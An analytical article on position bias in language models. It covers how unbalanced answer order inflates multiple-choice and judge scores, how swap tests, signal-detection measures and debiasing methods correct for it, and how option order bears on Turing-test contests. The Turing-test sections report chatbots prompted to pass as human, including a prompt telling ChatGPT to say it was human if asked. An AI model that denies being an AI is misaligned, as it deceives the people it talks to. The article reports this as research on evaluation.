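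Harder questions can reveal a preference that easier ones hide, so two studies may seem to disagree because only one used questions hard enough to reveal it. But difficulty alone doesn't turn a preference for the first option into one for the second.

### What reasoning changes

Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap between positions for most of the models that Li and colleagues tested in English. The gap fell from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. It did not change for GPT-5.2, and it widened slightly for DeepSeek-V3.2, which had almost no gap to begin with.

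Li and colleagues found almost no position bias in models that reason at length, but their evidence for multiple-choice questions comes from two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose more evenly among answer positions when it reasoned at length, while DeepSeek-V4 had so little bias without longer reasoning that it could hardly improve.

Lehmann and colleagues asked three Qwen3 models to compare two things, letting them write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering. With this reasoning, the effect of option order became negligible in the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and shrank but remained important in the 1.7-billion model. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, mostly because the models' answers agreed more often with their own figures.

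In some of the examples Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce figures to justify it. In others, it skipped the reasoning or recalled different figures from those it gave when asked directly. If option order influences which answer the model starts with, justifying that answer afterwards could preserve the bias instead of removing it.

Turning on a reasoning setting also doesn't guarantee that a model will reason. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of its replies at low effort. With a budget of about 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven. At maximum effort it typically wrote 656 tokens, and its lean towards the last-printed word fell from about 6 percentage points to 1, but its preference between the words "yes" and "no" persisted. Researchers who report only the setting, and not how much the model wrote, could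 therefore wrongly conclude that reasoning has no effect on position bias.

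## How unbalanced order inflates a score, and how to correct it

On a balanced test, someone who knows none of the answers scores 50% whichever position they favour. Most models can identify some of the correct answers, so option order can change their scores only on the rest.

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and gets those right in either order. On the rest it guesses, and it picks the second option with probability $g$. As before, $p$ is the share of questions whose correct answer comes second, and here it is the same for known and unknown questions. Its guesses succeed at the rate already given for someone who ignores content, so the expected accuracy is

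$$A = k + (1-k)\,[\,pg + (1-p)(1-g)\,]$$

Take a model that knows half the answers, on a test where 80% of the correct answers come second:

| When guessing, the model picks | Score with 80% of answers second | Score on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| always the second option | 90% | 75% |
| the second option 70% of the time | 81% | 75% |
| each option equally often | 75% | 75% |
| always the first option | 60% | 75% |

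The same unbalanced test adds 15 points to the score of a model that leans towards the second option and takes 15 points from one that leans towards the first.

The usual correction for guessing makes the error worse because it doubles the part of the score that came from order. On a two-option test, it estimates the share known as $2A-1$, assuming one lucky guess for every wrong answer. This gives 80% known instead of 50% for the model that always guesses second, and 20% for the model that always guesses first.

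The inflation, compared with a balanced test, is

$$A - \frac{1+k}{2} = 2(1-k)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(g-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Because the three factors multiply, moderate values produce a small effect. If 60% of the correct answers come second and the model guesses second 70% of the time, a model that knows half the answers gains 2 points. A model that knows 90% of the answers gains only 3 points, even if 80% of the correct answers come second and it always guesses second.

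Unbalanced order can still place a weaker model above a stronger one. A model that can answer 60% of the questions without guessing, and guesses evenly between A and B on the rest, scores 80% on the unbalanced test, while the model that can answer only half without guessing scores 90%.

Zheng and colleagues reversed the ranking of two models by moving every correct answer in the MMLU exam to A. With the original order, Llama-30B scored 53.1% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 67.2%. With every correct answer at A, Llama-30B scored 68.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 65.3%. No real exam has all its answers at A, so these figures show how much order could change a score rather than its effect on real exams.

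The same caution applies to a result in *SCOPE*, by Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025). Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when the researchers put the correct answers only in positions that the model seldom chose. The drop mostly shows how much an unfavourable order can lower a score, although the researchers read it as evidence that position had inflated the original score. Shuffling the options is a better test of inflation, and in a separate run it lowered the score from 67.6% to 64.6%.

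When Jeong and colleagues both shuffled the options and removed their letters, accuracy fell to 23.8%, which they attribute to the loss of shortcuts. That explanation seems doubtful, because removing the letters alone left accuracy at 67.1%. A fall to about the chance score for four options looks more like a problem with scoring unlabelled answers.

### What a swap test can recover

A swap test can estimate $k$ even if we don't know which position the model favors, provided each question gets a fresh prompt. The model answers the questions it knows correctly in both orders. When it guesses, it is right with probability $g$ if the correct answer is second and $1-g$ if it is first.

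If the two guesses are independent, both are right with probability $g(1-g)$. Both are wrong with probability $(1-g)g$, which is the same number. Let $R$ be the share of questions the model gets right in both orders and $W$ the share it gets wrong in both. Then

$$R - W = [\,k + (1-k)g(1-g)\,] - (1-k)g(1-g) = k$$

For example, here are the expected results for 100 questions when the model knows 50 of them and guesses second 80% of the time:

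| | Right in both | Wrong in both | Second both times | First both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessed | 8 | 8 | 32 | 2 |
| Total | 58 | 8 | 32 | 2 |

Subtracting 8 from 58 gives the 50 known questions. The ratio of the last two columns, 16 to 1, is the square of the odds that a guess goes to the second option, so guesses favor that option by 4 to 1.

A language model's repeated guesses are probably not independent. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which used language models to repeat several political science studies, resent 493 pairwise requests unchanged and got the same winner in 98.6% of cases.

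The estimate of $k$ doesn't require the guesses in the two orders to be independent, only that the model favor the same position equally strongly in both. A model that always guesses the second option is right exactly once on every guessed pair, so those pairs add nothing to $R$ or $W$. With any other constant lean, the model still averages one right answer per guessed pair, so it is right in both orders as often as it is wrong in both, and these pairs cancel out. The difference $R-W$ always equals twice the average accuracy over the two orders, minus one, which is the usual correction for guessing, applied to a balanced score.

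Learned errors are a more serious problem. A model that has learned that the Danube is longer than the Nile gets that question wrong in both orders. If it has learned such errors for a share $m$ of the questions, $R-W$ equals $k-m$, which understates how much it has learned correctly.

Chan and colleagues published the four counts for OLMo-2's 32-billion-parameter model, so readers can check for this. If all the double failures came from independent guesses, $W$ would equal the square root of the product of the "always first" and "always second" shares.

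| Task | Right in both minus wrong in both | Wrong in both | Wrong in both if guesses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 11.6% | 7.9% | 2.7% |
| Box office | 29.0% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Founding year | 4.2% | 30.4% | 5.5% |
| Student numbers | 43.9% | 9.3% | 3.3% |
| Country area | 69.0% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

Every row has more double failures than independent guessing predicts. In the founding-year row, the model chose the same university in both orders for 65% of the pairs, and that choice was wrong almost as often as it was right. Something other than position, such as mistaken dates or greater familiarity with one of the names, made it prefer those universities.

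Familiarity can also inflate the estimate. In OLMo-2's training text, countries mentioned more often tend to be larger (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales). A model that picks the more familiar country will therefore often be right in both orders without knowing either area. A swap test doesn't correct for this or any other shortcut unrelated to order.

The two answers to a question, one for each order, should count as one observation. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas that uses models as judges, points out that counting them separately would double the apparent sample. In the 100-question example, the standard error of $R-W$ is about 6 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 would take about 1,000 questions.

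Some studies instead report the gap between the best and worst scores that reordering can produce. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* by choosing the most and least favourable order for each question, knowing the correct answer. GPT-4 scored 57% on abstract algebra with the original order, 27% with the worst orders and 80% with the best.

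This gap reflects both a preference for one position and plain inconsistency. On a two-option test, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest at random would answer a quarter of the questions differently when the order is swapped. Choosing the orders after seeing its answers could therefore move its score by 25 points, even though it favours neither position. The gap must also shrink as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, so the correlation that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found between the gap and the error rate only partly supports their view that order matters most when a model is unsure.

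### Separating sensitivity from bias

The calculations so far treat every answer as either known or guessed. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments from uncertain evidence, treats knowledge as a matter of degree. For an "A or B" question, it assumes the model has noisy evidence about which option is correct and picks the second option whenever the evidence for it passes a threshold. Sensitivity is how well the evidence distinguishes questions where the first option is correct from those where the second is. Position bias is a threshold set too low, which favors the second option, or too high, which favors the first.

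Let $H$ be how often the model picks the second option when it is correct, and $F$ how often it picks the second option when the first is correct. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models decide to act, uses the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a negative $c$ here means a lean towards the second option. For choices between two options, researchers often divide $d'$ by $\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same test.

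Two answerers can have the same accuracy but different sensitivity ($d'$). In an example adapted from the University of Birmingham's course notes *Signal Detection Theory*, one answerer is right 80% of the time whether the correct answer comes first or second. Another is right 98% of the time when it comes second and 62% when it comes first. Both score 80% on a balanced test, but $d'$ is 1.68 for the first answerer and 2.36 for the second. Without the bias, the second answerer would score about 88%.

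Signal detection theory disagrees with the guessing model, under which both answerers know 60% of the answers and a balanced test fully corrects for the bias. Under signal detection theory, a balanced test stops the bias from raising the score, but the bias still makes the model get some questions wrong when it had weak evidence for the right answer. Signal detection theory seems closer to how language models behave, since their preferences for an option usually vary in strength.

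Signal detection theory assumes that changing the bias does not change sensitivity ($d'$). *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models by changing their response bias and found it approximately true. Across 72 comparisons, $d'$ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where no condition had pushed the answers almost entirely to one side, the threshold changed reliably every time, while $d'$ did so in only three.

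The choice of method can matter a lot. In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked a small Llama 2 model whether film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It was right on 100% of the positive reviews and 15% of the negative ones. They traced this to a preference for the letter B. When they changed the labels to P and N, the model was right on 75% of the positive reviews and 96% of the negative ones.

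The correction for guessing would put the model's knowledge at 15% before the change and 71% after it. Signal detection gives a $d'$ of 2.4 after the change. Before the change, $d'$ was about 2.7 if the model got all of the roughly 5,000 positive reviews right (with the customary adjustment of half an error), but only 1.5 if "100%" was 99.5% rounded up. So the model may have been just as able to tell the reviews apart before the change. The method's main practical weakness, as this example shows, is that $z$ becomes unstable near 0% and 100% and is infinite at both.

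Calculating $d'$ from a single overall score doesn't avoid bias. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) converts accuracy on 2,000 four-option questions into a sensitivity figure, and the standard conversion assumes that the answerer favours no position. In *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) explain that when a person in a vision test has to say which of two intervals contained a faint pattern, accuracy in the interval they favour overstates how well they can see.

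### GPT-3's five answers again

GPT-3 got one of Lacker's five questions wrong, and it was the only one whose correct answer came first. If the error had nothing to do with order and all five questions were equally hard, it would still fall on that question one time in five, so the transcript is weak evidence for the rule.

We can also compare how probable the whole pattern is under different assumptions. Suppose a model answers a share $k$ of questions correctly regardless of option order, and otherwise picks the second option with probability $g$. The probability that it gets the four questions whose correct answer is second right and the other one wrong is $[\,k+(1-k)g\,]^4(1-k)g$.

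| Assumption | Probability of GPT-3's pattern |
|---|---|
| Knows nothing, always picks the second option | 100% |
| Knows half, picks the second option when guessing | 50% |
| Knows 60%, guesses evenly | 8% |
| Knows nothing, guesses evenly | 3% |

A model with no lean fits the answers best if we assume it knows 60% of them, and the pure last-option rule still beats it by 12 to 1. That ratio overstates the evidence for the rule, which only came up because it fits all five answers. Someone looking for patterns could have settled on several others, such as a preference for whichever object was new to the session. The questions also weren't equally hard. If the toaster and the pencil were the hardest pair, as Lacker suspected, an error there is less of a coincidence.

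The table is even weaker evidence of how much GPT-3 knew. A model that knew half the answers and otherwise picked the second option would produce this pattern half as often as a model that knew nothing and always picked the second option. GPT-3 was right on four out of four questions in one position and none out of one in the other. Averaging its accuracy over the two positions gives 50%, but one of those two accuracies comes from a single question.

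Asking the same five questions again with the options reversed would have helped a great deal. A model that always picks the last option would then get four questions wrong and the toaster question right, while a model relying on knowledge would mostly repeat its earlier answers.

### Balancing the questions

The simplest remedy is counterbalancing, in which the test's author puts the correct answer second in exactly half of the questions, chosen at random. This removes the inflation and requires no extra queries.

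The order also has to be balanced within each type of question. Suppose a model leans towards the second option in "heavier" questions and the first in "lighter" ones. If a test puts all the "heavier" answers second and all the "lighter" answers first, half of its answers are second overall, but the model's lean still helps it on every question. This is plausible, because OLMo-2 leaned in different directions on different tasks.

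Tossing a coin to order the options in each question is easier but leaves some imbalance, especially in short tests. With ten questions, the correct answer comes second in eight or more of them 5.5% of the time, and first in eight or more equally often. With 100 questions, it comes second in 60 or more about 3% of the time. For a model that knows half the answers and always picks the second option when guessing, random order on a 100-question test typically moves the score by about 2.5 points. If every model takes the same shuffled test, they all face the same imbalance, so testing more models doesn't average it out.

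For existing tests, the easiest step is to report the score of the last-option rule next to the models' scores. That score is $p$, which anyone with the answer key can calculate. This baseline shows how much a model could have gained from order, but not whether it did.

If the individual answers are available, one can calculate accuracy separately for answer-second and answer-first questions and average the two. In the guessing model, this gives $(1+k)/2$, the balanced score, without any new queries. It works badly when one position has very few questions, as with Lacker's five, or when the questions in one position are harder.

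Asking the model to be fair is even easier, but it doesn't seem to work. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and asked it to consider them without bias. The variation in its accuracy between positions rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

### Combining the two orders

Asking every question in both orders only doubles the number of queries, whereas a multiple-choice question with four options has 24 possible orders. Zheng and colleagues use four of the 24, rotating the list so that each option appears in each position once.

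The two answers then need combining. In the invented example where content favoured the toaster by 3 to 1, the model gave it a probability of 43% when it came first and 92% when it came second. Three ways of combining these figures give different results:

| Method | Probability of "toaster" | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 68% | 2.1 to 1 |
| Multiply the odds and take the square root | 75% | 3 to 1 |
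| Take the smaller probability for each option, then rescale | 85% | 5.6 to 1 |

All three methods give the toaster as the answer, so the choice of method doesn't affect the accuracy score here, only how confident the model appears.

Averaging over both orders understates the evidence. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate by how much for models that judge which of two replies is better. Let $D$ be the difference between how often a judge picks the first and the second of two equally good replies. For small differences in quality, averaging multiplies the judge's measured sensitivity by about $1-D^2$. A judge that picks the first of two equal replies 90% of the time has a $D$ of 0.8, so it appears only about 36% as sensitive as it is.

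This can make a biased judge look incompetent. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating each judge's position bias and sensitivity together. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, adding the position term moved GPT-4 ahead of an early Claude model into first place, in agreement with human votes.

Averaging also hides which answers depended on order. *What Proves You Wrong* therefore lists those pairs separately, as comparisons the judge can't settle. Counting how often the judge chose each position in these pairs can show the direction of the bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in both orders and chose the second summary both times in 794 pairs, but the first both times in only one.

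### Estimating the lean and removing it

PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, avoids asking every question twice. It asks a small sample of the questions, say 5%, with the options in several orders to estimate how much the model favours each slot. It then divides that preference out of the model's answers to the remaining questions, which it asks only once.

With two options, the lean is again the square root of the product of the odds from the two orders. In the toaster example it is 4 to 1 for the second option. PriDe averages such estimates over the sample. If the model then gives the second option in a new question a probability of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, dividing by 4 gives odds of 7 to 12, so the answer changes to the first option. The second option now wins only if the model gives it a probability above 80%.

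A 5% sample adds only 5% to the number of queries on a two-option test and 15% on a four-option test. Like Zhao and colleagues' calibration with empty questions, the method doesn't require the correct answers. It does require the model's probabilities, which GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't provide, so Zheng and colleagues had to approximate them by sampling 100 answers per question.

The main risk is that the lean in the sample may not apply to the rest of the test. Zheng and colleagues found that their estimates carried over reasonably well between school subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. Estimates could carry over less well between types of "A or B" question. OLMo-2 leaned strongly towards the second name on birth-year questions but towards the first name on box-office questions, so using the birth-year estimate to correct its box-office answers would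 strengthen the lean there. A separate estimate for each type of question would reduce this risk.

SCOPE also estimates a model's lean, using many prompts with no content, but then changes the test instead of the model's answers. It places correct answers more often in the positions the model picks less often. This prevents inflation but can make scores too low. If a model guesses second 80% of the time, only 20% of the correct answers on its two-option test would be second. Its guesses would be right 32% of the time, so if it knew half the answers, it would score 66% instead of the 75% it would get on a balanced test. Models with different leans would also take different tests, which makes their scores harder to compare.

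### The minimum rule

OpenAI used the rule in the last row of the toaster table in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether ChatGPT treats users differently depending on their names. A model compared two replies and answered A for one, B for the other, or C for no relevant difference. It often favored the same letter, A or B, even after the replies had swapped places.

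They ran each comparison in both orders and kept the smaller of the two probabilities for each verdict. If $p$ now stands for the probabilities in the original order and $q$ for those after the swap, the combined values are

$$r_A \propto \min(p_A, q_B), \quad r_B \propto \min(p_B, q_A), \quad r_C \propto \min(p_C, q_C)$$

rescaled to add up to 1. The letters A and B cross over because the replies have changed places.

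Suppose the model gives A 60%, B 10% and C 30% in both orders, favouring the letter A regardless of the replies. Averaging gives 35% for each reply and 30% for "no difference", making "no difference" the least likely verdict. The minimum rule gives 20% for each reply and 60% for "no difference". It produces a verdict for one reply only if the model supports that reply in both orders, which is sensible when the aim is to avoid false alarms about harmful stereotypes.

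The rule is less suitable for a factual question with two options and no "can't tell", because it exaggerates the model's confidence, as in the toaster example. With a very strong position bias, evidence of 3 to 1 would come out as nearly 9 to 1. Eloundou and colleagues report that other ways of combining the two orders gave similar overall results, so their findings don't seem to depend on this choice.

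## What option order does to Turing-style tests

Some contests based on the Turing test give every program the same scripted questions and award points for correct, human-like answers, so a lucky guess at an "A or B" question earns points. In others, a judge talks freely with a program and a person and then decides which is which. The judge may never ask an "A or B" question, and a lucky guess at one matters only if it affects the decision.

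For the 2011 Loebner Prize, the University of Exeter used a scripted list of questions to narrow 13 programs to four finalists, which then talked with judges.

### The last-option rule at the 2011 Loebner Prize

All 13 programs answered the same 20 questions. The next stage was an audience vote, but the voting equipment could handle only ten programs, so the organisers first scored the answers themselves. A correct answer that also sounded human got one point, a partly correct one got half a point, and anything else got zero. The lowest scores were 0, 3.5, 5.5 and 5.5. The organisers couldn't separate the two programs that tied on 5.5, so they dropped both and sent the other nine to the vote.

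Four of the 20 questions named two options. A program that always chose the last one would have done well on most of them:

| Question | Answer under the last-option rule | Likely points |
|---|---|---|
| Which is larger, an ant or an anteater? | an anteater | 1 |
| Who is youngest, Steve or Jane? | Jane | 1 |
| Do you prefer white or black coffee? | black coffee | perhaps 1 |
| Are you a human or a computer? | a computer | probably 0 |

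The last answer is true of a chatbot but hardly human-like. The points are estimates, because the published results give only totals.

With no other abilities, such a program would have scored 2 or 3 out of 20 and been eliminated. The rule could have been more useful as an addition to a weak program. It would have raised the program that scored 3.5 to 6.5 if that program had earned nothing on the first three questions in the table. Either of the tied programs needed only another half point to take the tenth place in the vote. Whether the rule would have helped them depends on their answers, which are in the transcripts that the university published.

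Option order accounts for only part of those 3 points. A program that tossed a coin would get one of the two factual questions right on average, earn the coffee point whichever option it chose, and call itself human half the time. If the organisers gave full marks for calling itself human, the program would average 2.5 points, half a point less than the last-option rule. The rule scores one point more than the coin on the factual questions, but half a point less on the question about being human, because it selects the answer that it is a computer.

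By 2017, a rule based on option order would have helped even less in the selection round, because none of the questions named two options to choose from. Each answer could earn up to 2 points for plausibility. According to *turing test 2017 results*, Arckon's developer thought the scoring depended mainly on understanding what a question referred to, taking it as intended, and having common knowledge.

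### From the audience vote to the final

In the 2011 audience vote, 12 staff and students saw each question with all nine answers and picked the four most human-like. Tutor got the last spot in the final with 12.30% of the votes, and Mitsuku missed out with 11.84%. If everyone used every vote, there were 960 votes and the gap was about four. A single question could bring a program up to 12 votes, so one better answer could have put Mitsuku in the final. But the audience was voting for human-likeness, and a bare "an anteater" would have competed with eight other answers, some of them probably also correct.

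The order of the programs on the slides may have mattered more than the order of options in the questions. The organisers randomised the order of the nine programs once and kept it for all 20 questions. If voters tended to choose answers near the top of the slide, the same programs benefited every time. A new random order for each question would have spread that advantage among the programs.

In the final, each of four judges talked to every program alongside a person, and none mistook a program for the human. The judges also ranked the programs. Chip Vivant's average rank was 3 and Tutor's 3.25, so third prize depended on one place in one judge's ranking. Loebner judges had used rankings since the first contest. Stuart Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* explains that a judge in a Turing test makes one decision, which is right or wrong, but the contest needed a winner, so its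 judges ranked everyone from least to most human. One good answer could more easily change a close ranking than convince a judge that a program was a person.

Suzette fooled one judge at the 2010 Loebner Prize, but not with factual answers. In Slashdot's *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge* (2010), its developer describes how the program's replies became irritated, then angry, then bored, and how it threatened to hang up. The human in that round had been vague and confusing, and the judge voted for Suzette. No other program fooled a judge, so that vote won Suzette the contest.

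### Eugene Goostman and the shoebox

The chatbot Eugene Goostman plays a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. In 2014, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading promoted it as the first program to pass the Turing test, because it had convinced 33% of the judges at an event that it was human. Aaronson tried an online version, which may not have been the latest, and first asked, "Which is bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest?" Goostman replied that it couldn't make a choice right now and asked where he was from.

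The last-option rule would have answered "Mount Everest". One reader commented that this single question was enough to unmask the chatbot, so this simple rule would have got it past that reader's test. But the rule can't answer questions that name no options. Aaronson next asked one of these, how many legs a camel has, and Goostman guessed three. It gave the same answer for an ant.

Another reader suggested that a chatbot should respond to questions it can't understand with confusion or abuse, as an annoyed person might. Aaronson disagreed, because many chatbots already did this and he considered it an obvious sign of a chatbot. Suzette's success suggests that whether the tactic works depends on the judge. A correct answer about Mount Everest would have helped with a judge like Aaronson, who insisted on a straight reply, but might not have helped much with a judge more interested in the program's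 mood.

### What judges ask language models

The most informative recent tests are in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, in two windows, for up to five minutes, and then chose which was human. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, played 1,023 games. Some models received only basic instructions and background information. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

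A second experiment, with 396 games, lasted 15 minutes. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that judges could recognise a weak opponent.

| Machine | Time limit | How often judges chose the machine as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
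| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

If judges couldn't tell a machine from a person, they would pick the machine as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona much more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people it competed with.

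Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games. They made small talk in 61%, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the language or the flow of the conversation.

A Finnish test gave similar results with a newer model. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to identify ChatGPT 5.2 because everyday Finnish differs so much from the written language. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. That is too few games to rule out that the judges were moderately better than chance. But colloquial language, one of their favourite clues, clearly misled them. They cited it as a sign of a human in 23 assessments,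 and only two of those were right.

Pass rates from different kinds of test aren't directly comparable. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that in an earlier test, where judges talked to one witness at a time, they recognised real people as human only 66% of the time. Machines do worse when they have to speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the best English-speaking system for a human 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for human speakers. A tendency to pick the second option probably doesn't explain much of that gap, since listeners could also judge the voice.

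### Could "A or B" questions have changed the verdicts?

No study seems to have measured this effect, but Jones and Bergen's results allow a rough upper limit. Suppose that 12% of GPT-4.5's games included a knowledge or reasoning question, that every one of those games included a factual "A or B" question, and that GPT-4.5 won them all only because of the option order. Without those wins, its win rate would fall from 73% to 61%, still well above half. Under the same extreme assumption, Llama's would fall from 56% to 44%, which could turn its narrow pass into a failure.

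The real effect is probably far smaller. Suppose instead that a tenth of those games included a factual "A or B" question, that option order changed the model's answer in a fifth of these, and that every changed answer changed the verdict. With these invented figures, option order would affect about 0.24% of games, or less than one of the 254 that GPT-4.5 played with its persona. By comparison, the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points.

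A correct answer may not help the machine. Both a person and a model will say that an elephant is heavier than a mouse, so that answer doesn't help the judge tell them apart. On harder questions, a mistake can look human. Jones and Bergen found that judges who based their verdict on a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, and one judge decided a witness was human because the witness had made an error. A model that said a pencil is heavier than a toaster could therefore seem more or less human, depending on whether the judge took the answer for a human slip or a machine's ignorance.

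The direct question about identity is more sensitive to order. A program that always picked the last option would say it was a machine when asked "Are you a human or a machine?" and a human when asked "Are you a machine or a human?" Modern models rarely need to guess, because their instructions specify the answer. The Finnish prompt, for example, which ChatGPT had written, told the model to say it was human if anyone asked.

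Existing data could provide a better estimate. Jones and Bergen published all their transcripts, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turned 557 pairs of them into a test for automated judges. One could search the transcripts for factual "A or B" questions, record whether the correct answer came first or second, and compare the answers and the verdicts. There are fewer Finnish games, but the judge gave a verdict after each question, so one can see how a judge reacted to a single answer instead of to a whole conversation.

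### When the verdict itself depends on order

The judge's final decision is also a choice between two options, witness A or witness B. If the machine is in each position equally often, a judge who chooses by position will pick it half the time. Let $b$ be the share of verdicts that depend on position alone, and $w$ the machine's win rate in the rest. The overall win rate is then

$$W = (1-b)\,w + \frac{b}{2}$$

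Position bias in judges thus pulls every result towards 50%, which is the pass mark. It makes a failing machine look closer to passing, but it can't raise a machine's score above 50%, so it can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. If a fifth of those verdicts had depended only on position, GPT-4.5 would have won about 79% of the rest.

ELIZA's win rate of 23% puts an upper limit on $b$. At most 46% of the verdicts in its games could have depended on position, and that assumes no attentive judge ever chose ELIZA. The true share must be lower, because many judges chose ELIZA for other reasons, such as finding it too sarcastic or rude to be an AI.

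Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of order more directly in *Beyond pass or fail*. They showed judges two answers to a question about a short story, one after the other. A person had written one and a GPT model the other, and the judges had to identify either the human's answer or the AI's. In the experiments with GPT-4's answers, human judges were often wrong, but they showed no systematic preference for the first or second answer.

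As the judge in the same task, GPT-4 favoured the first answer. Its published sensitivity and bias imply that it chose the first about three quarters of the time when looking for the AI's answer, and a little over 60% of the time when looking for the human's. GPT-5, judging a later set of answers, was much more accurate and had no systematic preference when looking for the AI's answer. Anyone who uses a language model to judge Turing-test transcripts should therefore present each pair in both orders, at least until testing with the answers swapped shows that the model has no order bias.

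### Toddlers choose the second option, adults often the first

People have position biases too, so a judge who hopes to recognise a machine by its position bias has to allow for them. These biases are strongest in very young children. In *Cake or broccoli?*, Sumner, DeAngelis and colleagues (2019) asked 24 children of about two to make choices for a toy bear, such as whether it liked apples or bananas. Later they asked the same questions about another bear with the options swapped. When the children answered aloud, they chose the second option 85.2% of the time.

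When a child didn't answer, the researcher held up a picture of each option and asked again. Children who then pointed chose the second option only 51.6% of the time, close to chance. The bias therefore seems to come from saying the answer rather than from a general preference for the last option. The pictures may also have reduced the bias by keeping both options in view.

Recorded conversations between parents and children showed the same tendency, which faded by about the age of three. It reappeared when three- and four-year-olds had to choose between invented names for toys, and was stronger for longer names. Sumner and colleagues suggest that young children have trouble keeping both options in mind, so the last one is the easiest to repeat. This explanation doesn't apply to a language model, which still has both options in its prompt when it answers.

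But the bias makes both children's and models' answers harder to judge. A toddler who is asked whether they threw their food "on accident or on purpose" may reply with one of the phrases without understanding either. Sumner and colleagues warn that such answers may be weak evidence of what a child knows. A model's answer of "an elephant" may also be weak evidence of what it knows if the elephant was the second option.

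Adults often lean the other way in arbitrary choices and choose the first of two options, for example by answering "heads" to "heads or tails?". Since that phrase nearly always puts heads first, researchers would also have to ask "tails or heads?" to know whether people are following the order or like the word.

Preferences are a poor guide for a judge because a person can reasonably answer "tea" one minute and "coffee" the next. But most adults know that an elephant is heavier than a mouse and will say so in either order. The human judges in the GPT-4 experiments did not consistently favor one position, even on a factual question that they often got wrong. Order could still affect an adult who is purely guessing, so a judge should look for contradictions about things that almost everyone knows.

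### Can a judge expose a machine by swapping the options?

A judge could ask which is heavier, a toaster or a pencil, and a few messages later ask again with the options reversed. A program that always chose the last option would contradict itself. The original GPT-3 might have been caught this way, if its answer about the pencil came from such a rule.

A swap test is hard to run properly in a Turing-style conversation. Each question should get a fresh prompt, but in a conversation the model can see its previous answer and may repeat it. The typical five-minute conversation in the tests by Jones and Bergen had only eight messages, so the judge sent about four, and asking one question in both orders would use half of them. Asking the same thing twice may also puzzle the human witness, who could reply with a joke.

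A contradiction would be only modest evidence anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine contradicts itself on 30% of such pairs and a person on 10%, perhaps through carelessness or for fun. If the judge starts out undecided, a contradiction raises the probability that the witness is the machine from 50% to 75%, while two consistent answers lower it only to 44%. The test doesn't help the judge identify a model that contradicts itself no more often than people do, and many of the best current models probably come close to that on everyday comparisons.

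A machine's instructions can also make inconsistency look natural. The prompt in the Finnish test allowed the model to forget details, express uncertainty and change its view slightly during the conversation. Segersven and Henttonen found no benefit when judges relied on consistency with earlier answers, but judges did so in only nine of 178 assessments.

### Better questions for a judge

It's usually better to leave the options in the same order and change the adjective:

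| Question | Correct answer | Last-option rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which is heavier, a toaster or a pencil? | a toaster | a pencil |
| Which is lighter, a toaster or a pencil? | a pencil | a pencil |

A program that follows the rule says that the pencil is both heavier and lighter than the toaster. The second question isn't a repeat of the first, so a model can't get it right by copying its earlier answer, and a human witness is less likely to find it odd. A program can still infer the second answer from its first, so the two questions work best with other topics in between.

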